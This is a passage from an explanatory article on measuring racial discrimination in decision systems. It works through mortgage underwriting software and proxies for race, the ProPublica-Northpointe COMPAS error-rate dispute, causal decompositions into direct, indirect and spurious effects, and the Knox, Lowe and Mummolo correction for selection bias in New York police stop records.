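which may not be zero, because an underwriter can know an applicant's race. An underwriter, like an employer, would notice the same application arriving twice, so Bhutta and colleagues define discrimination as an average of this difference over the characteristics of Black applicants, and estimate it from records. The 2 points are their estimate before any allowance for hidden risk factors. A lender that accepts every recommendation adds no direct effect of its own, while one that overrules the software for Black applicants alone does, even though both can say truthfully that they use race-blind software.

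The direct effect of race on the software's recommendations is zero, but this measure leaves out most of the difference in outcomes. Bhutta and colleagues calculate that if lenders had followed the recommendations exactly, they would still have refused Black applicants about 9 percentage points more often than white applicants. That gap arises through inputs such as credit history, debts and savings.

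Choices about those inputs affect who passes. In 2021, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required a minimum score of 620 on Classic FICO, a credit score developed with data from the 1990s. Classic FICO ignored rent paid on time but deducted points for unpaid bills that reached a debt collector. Payday lenders, whose branches are mostly in neighbourhoods where people of colour live, reported missed payments but not those made on time. In August 2021, Fannie Mae announced that its software would start to count rent paid on time. That change could turn a refusal into an approval for a tenant with a short credit history, but the direct effect of race was zero both before and after it.

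Freddie Mac told The Markup that it checks whether inputs act as proxies for race, but wouldn't explain how. David Stevens, a former president of the Mortgage Bankers Association, said that such systems "by intent may not discriminate but by effect likely do".

### How a model recovers a race it never receives

Race can still influence a model's decisions after it is deleted from the data. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for loans, and all 200 are equally likely to repay. In the past, loan officers approved 90% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, and the difference was due purely to race. A company deletes the race column and trains a model to imitate these past decisions. The model's only input is whether an applicant has ever taken out a payday loan, which is true of 80 of the Black applicants and 20 of the white ones.

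Among the 100 people who have had a payday loan, the officers approved 60% of the 80 Black applicants and 90% of the 20 white applicants, for a total of 48 + 18 = 66. Among the 100 who haven't, they approved 12 Black applicants and 72 white applicants, for a total of 84. The model therefore learns to give people who have had a payday loan a score of 66% and everyone else a score of 84%. The company approves anyone who scores at least 75%.

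| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the old loan officers | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Average score from the model | 69.6% | 80.4% |
| Approved by the model | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The gap in average scores is smaller than the officers' 30-point gap because payday loans are an imperfect indicator of race. But applying the pass mark produces a 60-point gap in approvals, twice the officers' gap.

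The model counts a payday loan against an applicant because the loan stands in for race, which the model is not given. The same arithmetic distorted The Markup's audit, where race stood in for a missing credit score. The officers ignored payday loans, so the true effect of one was zero. But being Black lowered the chance of approval by 30 points, and the share of Black people is 60 points higher among those who have had a payday loan. The model therefore subtracts 30 × 0.6 = 18 points for a payday loan, which is the difference between 84 and 66.

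Suppose the company put race back into the training data. The model would then learn to take off 30 points for being Black and nothing for a payday loan. If the company then entered the same race for every new applicant, they would all get the same score. The payday loan would no longer act as a proxy for race, but using race in training may cause legal problems for a lender.

The model doesn't always harm the same people the officers did. It refuses 20 white applicants who have had payday loans and approves 20 Black applicants who haven't. These white applicants lost loans because of a rule the model learned from discrimination against Black people. No measure that compares the races one person at a time describes this harm well.

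The real mortgage programs learn from defaults, not from loan officers' past approvals, which removes this route but leaves a similar one. If Black borrowers default more often because of hardships that the data don't record, a feature associated with being Black will help predict default, and the model will give it weight. An accurate prediction of default may therefore depend partly on a proxy for race.

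### When a neutral rule does the harm

In United States law, a lending practice has a disparate impact when it makes no reference to a protected attribute but disproportionately harms a protected group, and the lender can't justify it as a business necessity. Even a practice that predicts repayment may be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the lender as well. The closest European concept is indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule disadvantages a group without adequate justification.

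The direct effect of race can't measure either of these, since it is zero for any rule that doesn't use race. Comparing similar applicants doesn't work either if "similar" means that they match on the disputed feature. In the example, comparing Black and white people who have all had payday loans would find no discrimination by the model. The total effect includes the harm, but it also includes everything else that race influences, and it doesn't isolate the practice the lender would have to change.

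A more useful approach is to intervene on the rule. Write G(r) for the refusal rate of Black applicants minus that of white applicants when the lender uses rule r. The impact of using r instead of an alternative r′ is

G(r) − G(r′)

In the example, the model refuses 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white ones, so G(r) is 60 points. Without the payday question, the model would give everyone the average approval rate of 75%, which just reaches the pass mark, so it would approve everyone. G(r′) would then be 0, making the question's impact 60 points. Since payday loans don't predict repayment in this example, the company has no business reason to keep the question.

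This measure combines both families. Each G is a conditional association, and the difference between the two Gs is the effect of an intervention that sets the lender's rule without changing any applicant's race.

Real rules are harder to judge because they usually predict something. Bhutta and colleagues note that overlays may be a disparate impact problem, since they fall more heavily on minority applicants and may not be fully justified when the government bears most of the risk of default. But stricter lenders have a lower rate of missed payments, which would help them plead business necessity.

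In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that Black Americans are more likely both to have an application rejected and to default. They compare six definitions of fairness and conclude that how fair the market looks depends crucially on the definition.

### Splitting the gap into direct and mediated parts

In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026) tries to measure the direct and indirect influence of race in one analysis. The analysis covers 89,465 applications for conventional home loans in New York State in 2022, including 6,744 from Black applicants. Lenders refused 17.0% of the Black applicants and 9.5% of the white ones.

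The method starts with the finances of white applicants in a given kind of neighbourhood. It predicts how often lenders would refuse people with those finances if they were Black and if they were white, and the difference between the two rates is the direct part. It then keeps race fixed at Black and replaces the white applicants' finances with the Black applicants'. The resulting change in the predicted refusal rate is the mediated part.

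| Part of the gap | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.9 points | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Through finances | 6.1 points | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| Total | 7.9 points | Not reported |

Debts relative to income account for 2.4 points of the mediated part, credit scores for 1.6, income for 1.4 and the size of the loan relative to the property for 0.7. If these figures are right, ending all direct discrimination would leave about three-quarters of the gap.

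The analysis assumes that nothing unrecorded links race to refusals, or race to finances, once the neighbourhood is held fixed. Rajamanickam says that it allows for unrecorded causes of both finances and refusals, such as inherited wealth. The proof doesn't bear this out. It treats the refusal rate among people who happen to have certain debts as the rate there would be if someone gave people those debts, and the two can differ if inherited wealth affects both. Debts are then a collider,

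race → debts ← inherited wealth → refusal

and holding them fixed can bias the direct part.

New York's public records don't contain credit scores either, so Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates for people who got loans and from lenders' stated reasons for rejecting those who didn't. An inferred score is therefore partly an effect of the decision it is supposed to explain, much as suburb was an effect of salary.

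The paper calls 1.9 points a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination. This is hard to accept, because the paper also says that errors in the inferred scores probably make the mediated part too small, which would tend to make the direct part too large. A sensitivity test gives another reason for doubt. The direct part means that lenders refuse Black applicants about 1.2 times as often as white applicants with the same finances. An unrecorded factor could account for this whole difference if it were associated with both race and refusal by a ratio of about 1.68. Rajamanickam concedes that this ratio is more modest than one would like, and an applicant's true credit history might well be such a factor.

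The direct estimate happens to match Bhutta and colleagues' 2 points. Their figure is more trustworthy because they had real credit scores and a hundred times as many applications. Both analyses concern the lender's final decision, so neither figure is a direct effect of race in the software, although Rajamanickam presents the method as a way to examine decisions by AI.

Rajamanickam equates the direct part with disparate treatment and the mediated part with disparate impact. The second match is too generous to complainants. Someone who already spends half their income on debts may struggle to repay a mortgage, and a refusal for that reason counts toward the 6.1 points of the mediated part even if a court would find it fully justified.

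### Disparate impact under federal law in late 2026

Two federal laws apply to mortgages. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers all credit, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing and the loans that pay for it. Regulators have turned against disparate impact under both laws, with different results so far.

Regulation B, which puts the credit law into practice, had included an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule removing the test, which it said the law doesn't recognise. The rule took effect on 21 July. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* notes that the ban on disparate treatment remains. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) says that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, and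 now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

Two groups of plaintiffs are challenging the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington in May but didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog. Written arguments in that case continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the other case on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Unless a court sets the rule aside, lenders are subject to the revised version.

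Liability for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act rests on a 2015 Supreme Court decision. In January 2026 the housing department proposed to repeal its disparate impact regulations, but Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) explains that the liability would survive under court precedent. An applicant denied a mortgage because of a neutral rule can therefore still bring a claim under the housing law, while an applicant denied a credit card because of the same rule has only the credit law, whose regulations no longer recognise the claim.

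The distinction between intention and effect now matters a great deal for software. A ban on intentional discrimination could presumably still apply to the loan clerk who set interest rates by neighbourhood to charge non-white applicants more. If a company's model learns the same proxy by itself, the company has no such purpose, so the ban might not apply.

States can still make their own rules. New Jersey adopted one on disparate impact. The Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

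## Error rates and race in the COMPAS risk score

COMPAS, the best-known risk score in American courts, doesn't take race as an input either. Made by a company then called Northpointe, it estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer themselves or officials fill in from criminal records. One is whether a parent ever went to jail. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and some Wisconsin judges saw them at sentencing.

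In May 2016 *Machine Bias*, an article by the investigative news organisation ProPublica, accused the COMPAS software of bias against Black people. It began with Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend. COMPAS scored her 8 out of 10. It gave a 3 to Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with a conviction for armed robbery who had shoplifted tools of about the same value. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for another theft. The pair are a poor comparison because they were 23 years apart in age, and ProPublica's own analysis found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher score.

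ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* followed defendants for two years after they were scored and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
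| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Share of those with higher scores who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Let A = 1 for a Black defendant and 0 for a white one, Y = 1 for a new arrest within two years, and Ŷ = 1 for a score of 5 or more. The false positive rate is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), the share of people with no new arrest who had scored 5 or more. The false negative rate is P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1), the share of people with a new arrest who had scored below 5.

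Northpointe based its reply on the last row. A higher score meant about the same thing for both races, and the company said one would expect the gap in errors from unbiased scoring of groups with different score distributions. ProPublica reported that the company said the error figures were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp supported the company's side in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Police had rearrested 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants rated low risk, 53% and 56% of those rated medium risk, and 73% and 75% of those rated high risk. Flores et al. also objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high categories. ProPublica had also tried counting only the high scores, which raised the ratio between the two false positive rates from about two to three.

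Each side had its arithmetic right. If p is the share of a group that reoffends and v is the share of its flagged members who do, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate)

The value of p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the first factor was 1.06 and 0.65 respectively. Even if v and the false negative rate had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

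These rates are easy to confuse. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that 45% of Black defendants with higher scores were misclassified, compared with 23% of white defendants. Those percentages are actually the shares of defendants who had higher scores among those who didn't reoffend. Among defendants with higher scores, the table shows that 805 of 2,174 Black defendants (37%) and 349 of 854 white defendants (41%) didn't reoffend.

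*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its data set. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes v. The false positive rate barely changes, because it is calculated only from people who didn't reoffend.

### The recorded outcome as a collider

A false positive rate is a conditional association that conditions on the recorded outcome. If race and a trait that the software uses both affect whether police arrest someone again, that outcome is a collider. (Whether an arrest is a good record of an offence depends on whom the police stop.)

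Suppose a classifier flags everyone who has trait Z and ignores everything else. Half of each group has Z. In group 0, 20% of people without Z and 60% of people with Z reoffend. In group 1, the rates are 40% and 80%. With 200 people in each group, the numbers are as follows.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| With Z (flagged), reoffend | 60 | 80 |
| With Z (flagged), don't reoffend | 40 | 20 |
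| Without Z, reoffend | 20 | 40 |
| Without Z, don't reoffend | 80 | 60 |

The classifier flags 100 of the 200 people in each group, and changing someone's group would never change the flag. Yet the false positive rate is 40/120 = 1/3 in group 0 and 20/80 = 1/4 in group 1. The path that produces the gap is

group → Y ← Z → Ŷ

Members of group 1 are more likely to reoffend whether or not they have Z, so those who don't reoffend are disproportionately people without Z. Group 1's reoffenders are also disproportionately people without Z, and the classifier flags 67% of them, compared with 75% of reoffenders in group 0. Group 1 therefore seems to be treated more leniently within each outcome, although the classifier treats the groups identically. The groups also differ on Northpointe's preferred measure, since 60% of flagged people in group 0 reoffend, compared with 80% in group 1.

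The false positive gap can also go the other way. If 150 of the 200 people in group 1 had Z, the classifier would flag 30 of the 60 who didn't reoffend, a false positive rate of 1/2. Group 1 would then seem to be treated more harshly, even though the direct effect of group membership would still be zero.

ProPublica also ran a regression, which found Black defendants 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history, charge and later reoffending. Controlling for later reoffending conditions on the collider. In the invented example, that made the group with less reoffending look worse treated. The same bias may explain why ProPublica found, to its surprise, that women were 19% more likely than comparable men to get a higher score. For race, the bias should make the estimate too small, because police rearrested Black defendants more often,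 so it probably doesn't account for the 45%. The unrecorded answers to the questionnaire might account for it, since they cover matters such as education, jobs and friends' drug use.

### Direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap

*Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) divides a difference between groups into parts according to the paths that produce it. M stands for mediators, such as prior convictions, and Z now stands for characteristics, such as age, that are associated with race but not affected by it. M(0) is the value M would take if A were 0. The method compares four rates, shown here with invented figures.

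| Whose rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| White defendants as they are | 30% |
| The same people, if the software took them for Black and nothing else changed | 35% |
| The same people, if they had been Black and their criminal records had changed accordingly | 45% |
| Black defendants as they are | 55% |

The first step, 5 points, is the direct part. The second, 10 points, is the indirect part, which runs through criminal records. The last, also 10 points, is the spurious part, the difference that would remain if everyone were Black. It might arise because the Black defendants are younger. In symbols, with ŷ short for Ŷ = 1:

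DE(0→1) = P(ŷ_{A←1, M←M(0)} | A = 0) − P(ŷ | A = 0)

IE(1→0) = P(ŷ_{A←1, M←M(0)} | A = 0) − P(ŷ_{A←1} | A = 0)

SE(1→0) = P(ŷ_{A←1} | A = 0) − P(ŷ | A = 1)

The middle terms cancel, which leaves

P(ŷ | A = 1) − P(ŷ | A = 0) = DE(0→1) − IE(1→0) − SE(1→0)

The formula subtracts the indirect and spurious effects because they are measured from Black to white. In the example, 5 − (−10) − (−10) = 25 points. The formula holds for any classifier, including one whose inputs interact.

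A year later, Zhang and Bareinboim's *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* applied the same idea to error rates. Every false positive rate covers only people who didn't reoffend, and the imagined changes leave that outcome fixed. Conditioning on Y can associate race with Z, and the spurious part includes this association. For the classifier that flags people by trait, the direct and indirect parts are both 0 and the spurious part is −1/12, which correctly describes how the gap of 1/4 − 1/3 arose.

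### Three classifiers with the same gap

Zhang and Bareinboim use a small example to show that one can infer little about the causes of an error rate from the rate itself. Race, prior convictions and a demographic characteristic are each coded 0 or 1, and the three values match for every person. Three classifiers each use a different one of these variables to flag people. All three flag every Black person who doesn't reoffend and no white person who doesn't, so each has a false positive gap of 1, the largest possible. The gap is entirely direct for the classifier that uses race, entirely indirect for the one that uses prior convictions, and entirely spurious for the one that uses the demographic characteristic.

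*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) makes the general claim that statistical measures alone can't separate such mechanisms, even with unlimited data. A flip test identifies the classifier that uses race, because the test can enter combinations of inputs that never occur in the population. The test gives zero for the other two classifiers, and distinguishing them requires knowing how race is related to convictions and to the demographic characteristic.

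Equal error rates can be just as uninformative. In a simulation, Zhang and Bareinboim trained one classifier for accuracy alone and another that also had to halve the gap in false positive rates. Both were right 90.4% of the time, and the gap shrank from −47.6 points to −23.8 (negative because the disadvantaged group had fewer false positives). But the direct part of the gap, which counted against that group, rose from 38.1 points to 62.0. The second classifier had reduced the gap by penalising group membership more heavily. When they instead limited each of the gap's three parts, the gap was again −23.8 points, the direct part fell to 19.1, and accuracy dropped only to 90.1%.

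### Why records may not settle the split

An analyst who has the classifier can find three of the four rates in the split. The first and last come straight from the records, and the second comes from rerunning the classifier on white defendants with only the race entry changed. The third rate is the difficult one, because it describes white defendants as they would be if they had been Black from the start, with criminal records to match. No file contains those people. If no hidden variable affects more than one of the recorded ones, an analyst can substitute recorded people for them:

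DE(0→1) = Σ [P(ŷ | A = 1, m, z) − P(ŷ | A = 0, m, z)] P(m | A = 0, z) P(z | A = 0)

IE(1→0) = Σ P(ŷ | A = 1, m, z) [P(m | A = 0, z) − P(m | A = 1, z)] P(z | A = 0)

SE(1→0) = Σ P(ŷ | A = 1, m, z) P(m | A = 1, z) [P(z | A = 0) − P(z | A = 1)]

Each sum runs over all values of m and z. The second formula, for instance, assumes that a white 20-year-old would have had the criminal record of a typical Black 20-year-old if he had been Black. This assumption is wrong if Black and white 20-year-olds differ in some unrecorded way that race didn't cause and that affects their records. Several splits could then fit the same file equally well, however large it is. Statisticians call such effects unidentified.

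Conditioning on reoffending makes the split of an error rate harder to estimate. Zhang and Bareinboim's theorem requires the analyst to block every non-causal path between reoffending and prior convictions. Convictions probably affect reoffending directly, and the analyst can't block that path because there is no variable between the two.

They had this problem with classifiers they trained on the Broward County data. One that used race, demographics and prior convictions had a false positive gap of 7.7 points, and adding a constraint reduced the gap to 0.5. The theorem covered neither version, so they did not estimate the direct parts and trained new classifiers without prior convictions. The direct part then had a magnitude of 6.6 points for the unconstrained classifier and 1.5 for the constrained one. A final version that limited the direct part itself reduced it to 0.1, with an accuracy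 of 72.1% compared with the original's 74.6%.

An analysis that drops one of a classifier's inputs so that a theorem applies doesn't audit the original classifier. Anyone who has the classifier can measure the direct part without dropping the input, by averaging flip tests over the white people who didn't reoffend. The indirect and spurious parts can't be measured without further assumptions. For COMPAS, outsiders couldn't measure the direct part either, because they had the scores but neither the formula nor most of the 137 answers.

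### Bounds for COMPAS

When an effect isn't identified, the records may still rule out some values. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, use this to bound the effects of race, age and sex on COMPAS scores. An algorithm first looks for causal graphs that fit the data, and the researchers discard arrows that make no sense, such as one from prior convictions to age. They then sample thousands of complete causal models that fit the graph and the records, calculate the effect in each, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

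Rho and colleagues prove that with four recorded yes-or-no variables, a hidden variable with 2⁴ + 1 = 17 possible values is enough to reproduce any pattern in the data together with the effect in question. The search is therefore finite, even though hidden variables could in principle take any form.

The analysis reduces every variable to two values, so a score above 5 counts as high, and race is either African-American or other. The table gives the bounds in percentage points, with signs chosen so that the parts add up to the difference in rates.

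| Comparison | Direct part | Indirect part | Spurious part | Difference in rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus others | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Over 30 minus under 30 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Men minus women | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The interval for race is only 4.2 points wide because the chosen graph has no path by which race could affect the score. This fixes the direct and indirect parts at zero, so the spurious part equals the whole difference in rates, which anyone can calculate from the file. Rho and colleagues describe the interval as how much more likely a non-Black person would have been to receive a high score if they had been Black. Under their graph that change would be zero, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.

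The intervals for age better show what records can establish when a path is open. The interval for the direct part is 42 points wide, and the one for the spurious part is 58. Being over 30 seems to lower the score directly, but in another version of the estimate, based on hypothetically making the younger defendants older, the interval runs from −23.5 to +0.1, which just includes zero.

Other researchers assume that race can affect a person's criminal record, and they get a different split. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) finds a negligible direct effect in the COMPAS data and an indirect effect larger than the spurious one. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) estimates that white defendants' rate is 2.6 points lower than the rate would be if everyone were white, with about 85% of that difference due to age. About two-thirds of the defendants weren't white,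 so this corresponds to a spurious part of roughly 4 points on Rho and colleagues' scale, compared with their own estimate of about 25. The studies divide people by race differently, but most of the disagreement probably comes from whether the causal graph includes an arrow from race to prior convictions. Race has almost certainly influenced some people's criminal records in Florida, so the 25-point estimate is less credible.

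### Flipping race in four recidivism models

An auditor who has access to the model can skip most of this. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four kinds of model on data from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. Unlike COMPAS, these models used race as an input. Joshi ran a flip test on each person's race and counted the predictions that changed. The paper's text gives the number of records as 250,000, but its tables add up to 25,750.

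| Model | Predictions changed | Worse prediction as Black | Worse prediction as white | Gap in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 69 (0.3%) | 42 | 27 | 4.2 points |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 619 (2.4%) | 0 | 619 | 7.1 points |
| Random forest | 681 (2.6%) | 361 | 320 | 8.8 points |
| Gradient boosting | 717 (2.8%) | 132 | 585 | 5.4 points |

The last column is the false positive rate for Black people minus the rate for white people, where the false positive rate is the share of people who didn't reoffend but were predicted to. Every model has a higher rate for Black people. Yet whenever race changed a prediction by linear discriminant analysis, being Black led to the more favorable prediction. A model would learn this if Black people in the data reoffended slightly less often than white people with the same recorded features. Removing race from that model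 would probably widen the gap in false positive rates.

Joshi tests whether the changes in each direction balance, and takes an imbalance in favour of Black people as a sign of reverse discrimination. Joshi finds that the changes balance for the random forest, but the model still predicted that 208 Black people would reoffend when it would have predicted the opposite had they been white.

The same study compared each person with the most similar person of the other race, much as situation testing does, and concluded that all four models were biased against Black people. The matches seem to have been very poor. For linear discriminant analysis, white people and their Black matches got different predictions 49% of the time, while random pairs would have differed about 46% of the time. So this comparison provides little evidence of how the models treat people who are really alike.

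### Who bears the mistakes

There is a good case for comparing error rates between races, whatever caused the difference. In Broward County, 805 Black defendants who didn't reoffend had been labelled higher risk. At the false positive rate for white defendants, there would have been about 421. A flip test on software that ignores race would show no effect for any of the 805, so it wouldn't reveal these errors. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system could be unbiased from the point of view of the person passing sentence but biased from the defendant's.

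A defendant who won't reoffend has a strong interest in a low false positive rate. People in a group whose rate is twice as high as another's can reasonably object, even if the cause is a difference in age or criminal records. A county choosing a cut-off should also know how many people the score will misclassify on each side of it.

Still, the false positive rate doesn't show whether Brisha Borden's race affected her risk score of 8. She was a false positive, but so were 349 white defendants. A judge also can't use the rate to decide her case, because it compares defendants according to whether they reoffend over the following two years, which nobody knows at the hearing.

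A gap in error rates isn't enough to win a discrimination case. Zhang and Bareinboim cite the Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision, which requires a strong causal connection from a practice to a disparity, rather than from race to a decision. To test for that connection, a county could compare error rates with and without the score, just as a lender could compare refusal rates with and without a question about payday loans. Flores and colleagues argue that the alternative to risk scores is the unaided judgment of officials, which may be more biased. Testing that requires knowing what people detained by judges would have done if released, and the records don't contain this information.

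## Police stops and the people missing from the records

Police officers made the decisions in this case, but the same problem affects classifiers. Companies and agencies often train and audit them on records that cover only people selected by an earlier decision. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer learns whether people work well only if it hires them. Similarly, police files describe the people officers stopped and leave out everyone they saw but did not stop.

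In an audit, a collider can be an input to the model, such as suburb, or an outcome the auditor holds fixed, such as reoffending. In police files, the collider is the stop that put a person in the file.

### A file that contains only stops

An encounter here means any occasion when an officer sees someone. Let A = 1 for a Black person and A = 0 for a white person, M = 1 if the officer stops the person, and Y = 1 if the officer uses force. The officer also judges how serious the encounter is, from what the person is doing and how threatening they seem, and much of that judgement never reaches the file. The graph includes the path

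race → stop ← seriousness → force

Race can also affect force directly, and it affects force through the stop because officers rarely use force on someone they haven't stopped. The stop is therefore a mediator as well as a collider. Every row in the file records a stop (M = 1), so any analysis of the file conditions on the collider. Deleting a column, as an auditor might do with suburb, doesn't change that.

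Suppose officers have 1,000 encounters with white people and 1,000 with Black people, and 200 of each 1,000 are serious. They stop Black people in every encounter but white people only in the serious ones.

| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Serious encounters | 200, all stopped | 200, all stopped |
| Force in serious encounters | 40 (20%) | 50 (25%) |
| Minor encounters | 800, none stopped | 800, all stopped |
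| Force in minor encounters | 0 | 32 (4%) |
| Force per stop | 40 of 200 (20%) | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) |
| Force per encounter | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) |

Officers use force on Black people more often than on white people in serious encounters, and only on Black people in minor ones. But an auditor who has only the stop records finds that officers used force on 20% of the white people they stopped and 8.2% of the Black people, a gap of 11.8 points that seems to favour Black people. This happens because the records include 800 minor stops of Black people, which lower their average, and omit the 800 white people whom officers let pass without a stop.

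If the file recorded seriousness, the auditor could compare serious stops with each other and find the correct difference of 5 points. She still couldn't make the comparison for minor stops, because the file has no white people in that group.

A classifier trained on these stops to predict force from race alone would reproduce the 11.8-point gap. A flip test would correctly measure the effect of race on the classifier's score, but the effect of race on the officers' behaviour is in the opposite direction.

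### How large the error is

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) worked out the size of this error in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*. They sort encounters by whether officers would stop a Black person and whether they would stop a white person. In an "always-stop" encounter, officers would stop a person of either race. In a "racial stop", they stop a Black person but would have let a white person pass. The recorded stops of Black people include both kinds, while those of white people are all always-stop encounters, provided that officers never stop someone for being white. The share of Black people's stops that are racial stops is ρ, which is 800/1,000 = 0.8 in the example.

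Knox and colleagues study the total effect of race on force in recorded encounters, starting from when the officer sees someone. This effect includes the decision to stop the person. If officers would have let a white person pass in the same situation, that person's risk of force is zero.

In words, the error in the simple comparison of stops has two parts, and ρ multiplies both. One part is the effect of race in always-stop encounters minus its effect in racial stops, multiplied by Black people's share of all stops. From this we subtract the other part, which is how much more often officers use force on Black people in always-stop encounters than in racial stops. In the example, the effect of race is 5 points in serious encounters and 4 in minor ones, and Black people make up 1,000 of the 1,200 stops, so the error is

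0.8 × [(1,000/1,200) × (5 − 4) − (25 − 4)] = −16.1 points

The true average effect over all 1,200 stops is 4.3 points, and 4.3 − 16.1 gives the misleading −11.8.

The error disappears when ρ = 0, that is, when officers don't discriminate in whom they stop. Otherwise it makes discrimination look smaller than it is, except in some unlikely special cases. This remains true even if the auditor's controls make race as good as random among encounters, because the error arises afterwards, when officers choose whom to stop.

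The result depends on four assumptions:

- Officers record every use of force.
- They never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority person pass.
- They use force at least as often in always-stop encounters as in racial stops.
- Once the auditor allows for recorded circumstances such as time and place, officers meet people of different races in comparable encounters.

The assumption about white people can fail, for instance when officers suspect a white person in a mostly Black neighbourhood of being there to buy drugs. Knox and colleagues repeated their analysis without drug stops and got similar results. The assumption about comparable encounters is harder to check without data on people whom officers didn't stop. Knox and colleagues say that without this assumption the range of possible effects is too wide to be informative, though they don't insist that it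 is true.

### What the stops can still establish

If the auditor knows ρ, she can correct the comparison for the Black people in the file:

effect of race = gap between stops + ρ × rate of force in white people's stops

In the example this is −11.8 + 0.8 × 20 = 4.2 points. Of the 82 uses of force on Black people, 42 would not have happened to white people, 10 of them in serious encounters and 32 in minor ones.

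The average effect over all stops is harder to find because it includes the white people in the file. To know how often officers would have used force on them had they been Black, the auditor needs the rate of force on Black people in serious encounters, but the file doesn't show which stops were serious. If all 82 uses of force happened in the 200 serious encounters, the rate there was 41% and the average effect is 7.0 points. If officers used force equally often in serious and minor encounters, the rate was 8.2% and the effect is 1.5 points. These two extremes are the bounds Knox and colleagues derive, and the true effect of 4.3 points lies between them.

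The auditor has to get ρ from a source other than the stop records. A file with five times as many stops of Black people could result from officers discriminating or from officers encountering more Black people, and Knox and colleagues say that almost any value of ρ is consistent with the stops alone.

### Five million stops in New York

Knox and colleagues applied the method to about 5 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013. The economist Roland Fryer had already analysed these records, controlling for the person's age and behaviour, the precinct, the time of day and many other factors.

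They used earlier research to estimate ρ. Gelman, Fagan and Kiss had compared stops with each group's previous arrests, and their results imply that differences in arrests left 32% of stops of Black people and 35% of stops of Hispanic people unexplained. Goel, Rao and Shroff had found that stops produced evidence of the suspected crime for 3.8% of white people and 2.5% of similar Black people. If the stops that officers would have made anyway produce evidence 3.8% of the time and the rest produce none, at least 1 − 2.5/3.8 = 34% of the stops of Black people were racial stops. The agreement between 32% and 34% is encouraging because the two methods have little in common. Both figures would be too high, though, if officers had good reasons for some of these stops that neither study could measure.

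| | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Extra handcuffings of Black people per 1,000 stops | 3.9 | At least 15.5 |
| Extra handcuffings of Hispanic people per 1,000 stops | 0.4 | At least 13.0 |
| Extra cases of pushing Hispanic people to a wall, per 1,000 stops | 2.4 | At least 22 |
| Uses of force on Black and Hispanic people because of race | 75,000 | 307,000 |
| The same as a share of all force on these groups | 10% | 39% |

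These figures include two later corrections. An *Erratum* changed the figure for pushing people to a wall from 26 to 22. Knox and colleagues then reported in a *Corrigendum* (2026) that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in the table for Black people. Correcting it lowers the minimum number of extra handcuffings from 16.6 to the 15.5 given above. The error doesn't affect their conclusions.

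Much of the increase comes from what the corrected figures count as an effect of race. If a third of stops would not have happened to white people, all the force in those stops counts, even if the officers would have treated a white person just as roughly after stopping them. This makes sense for someone handcuffed after a stop that discrimination caused, but the 307,000 figure doesn't show how often race changed an officer's decision about force during a stop.

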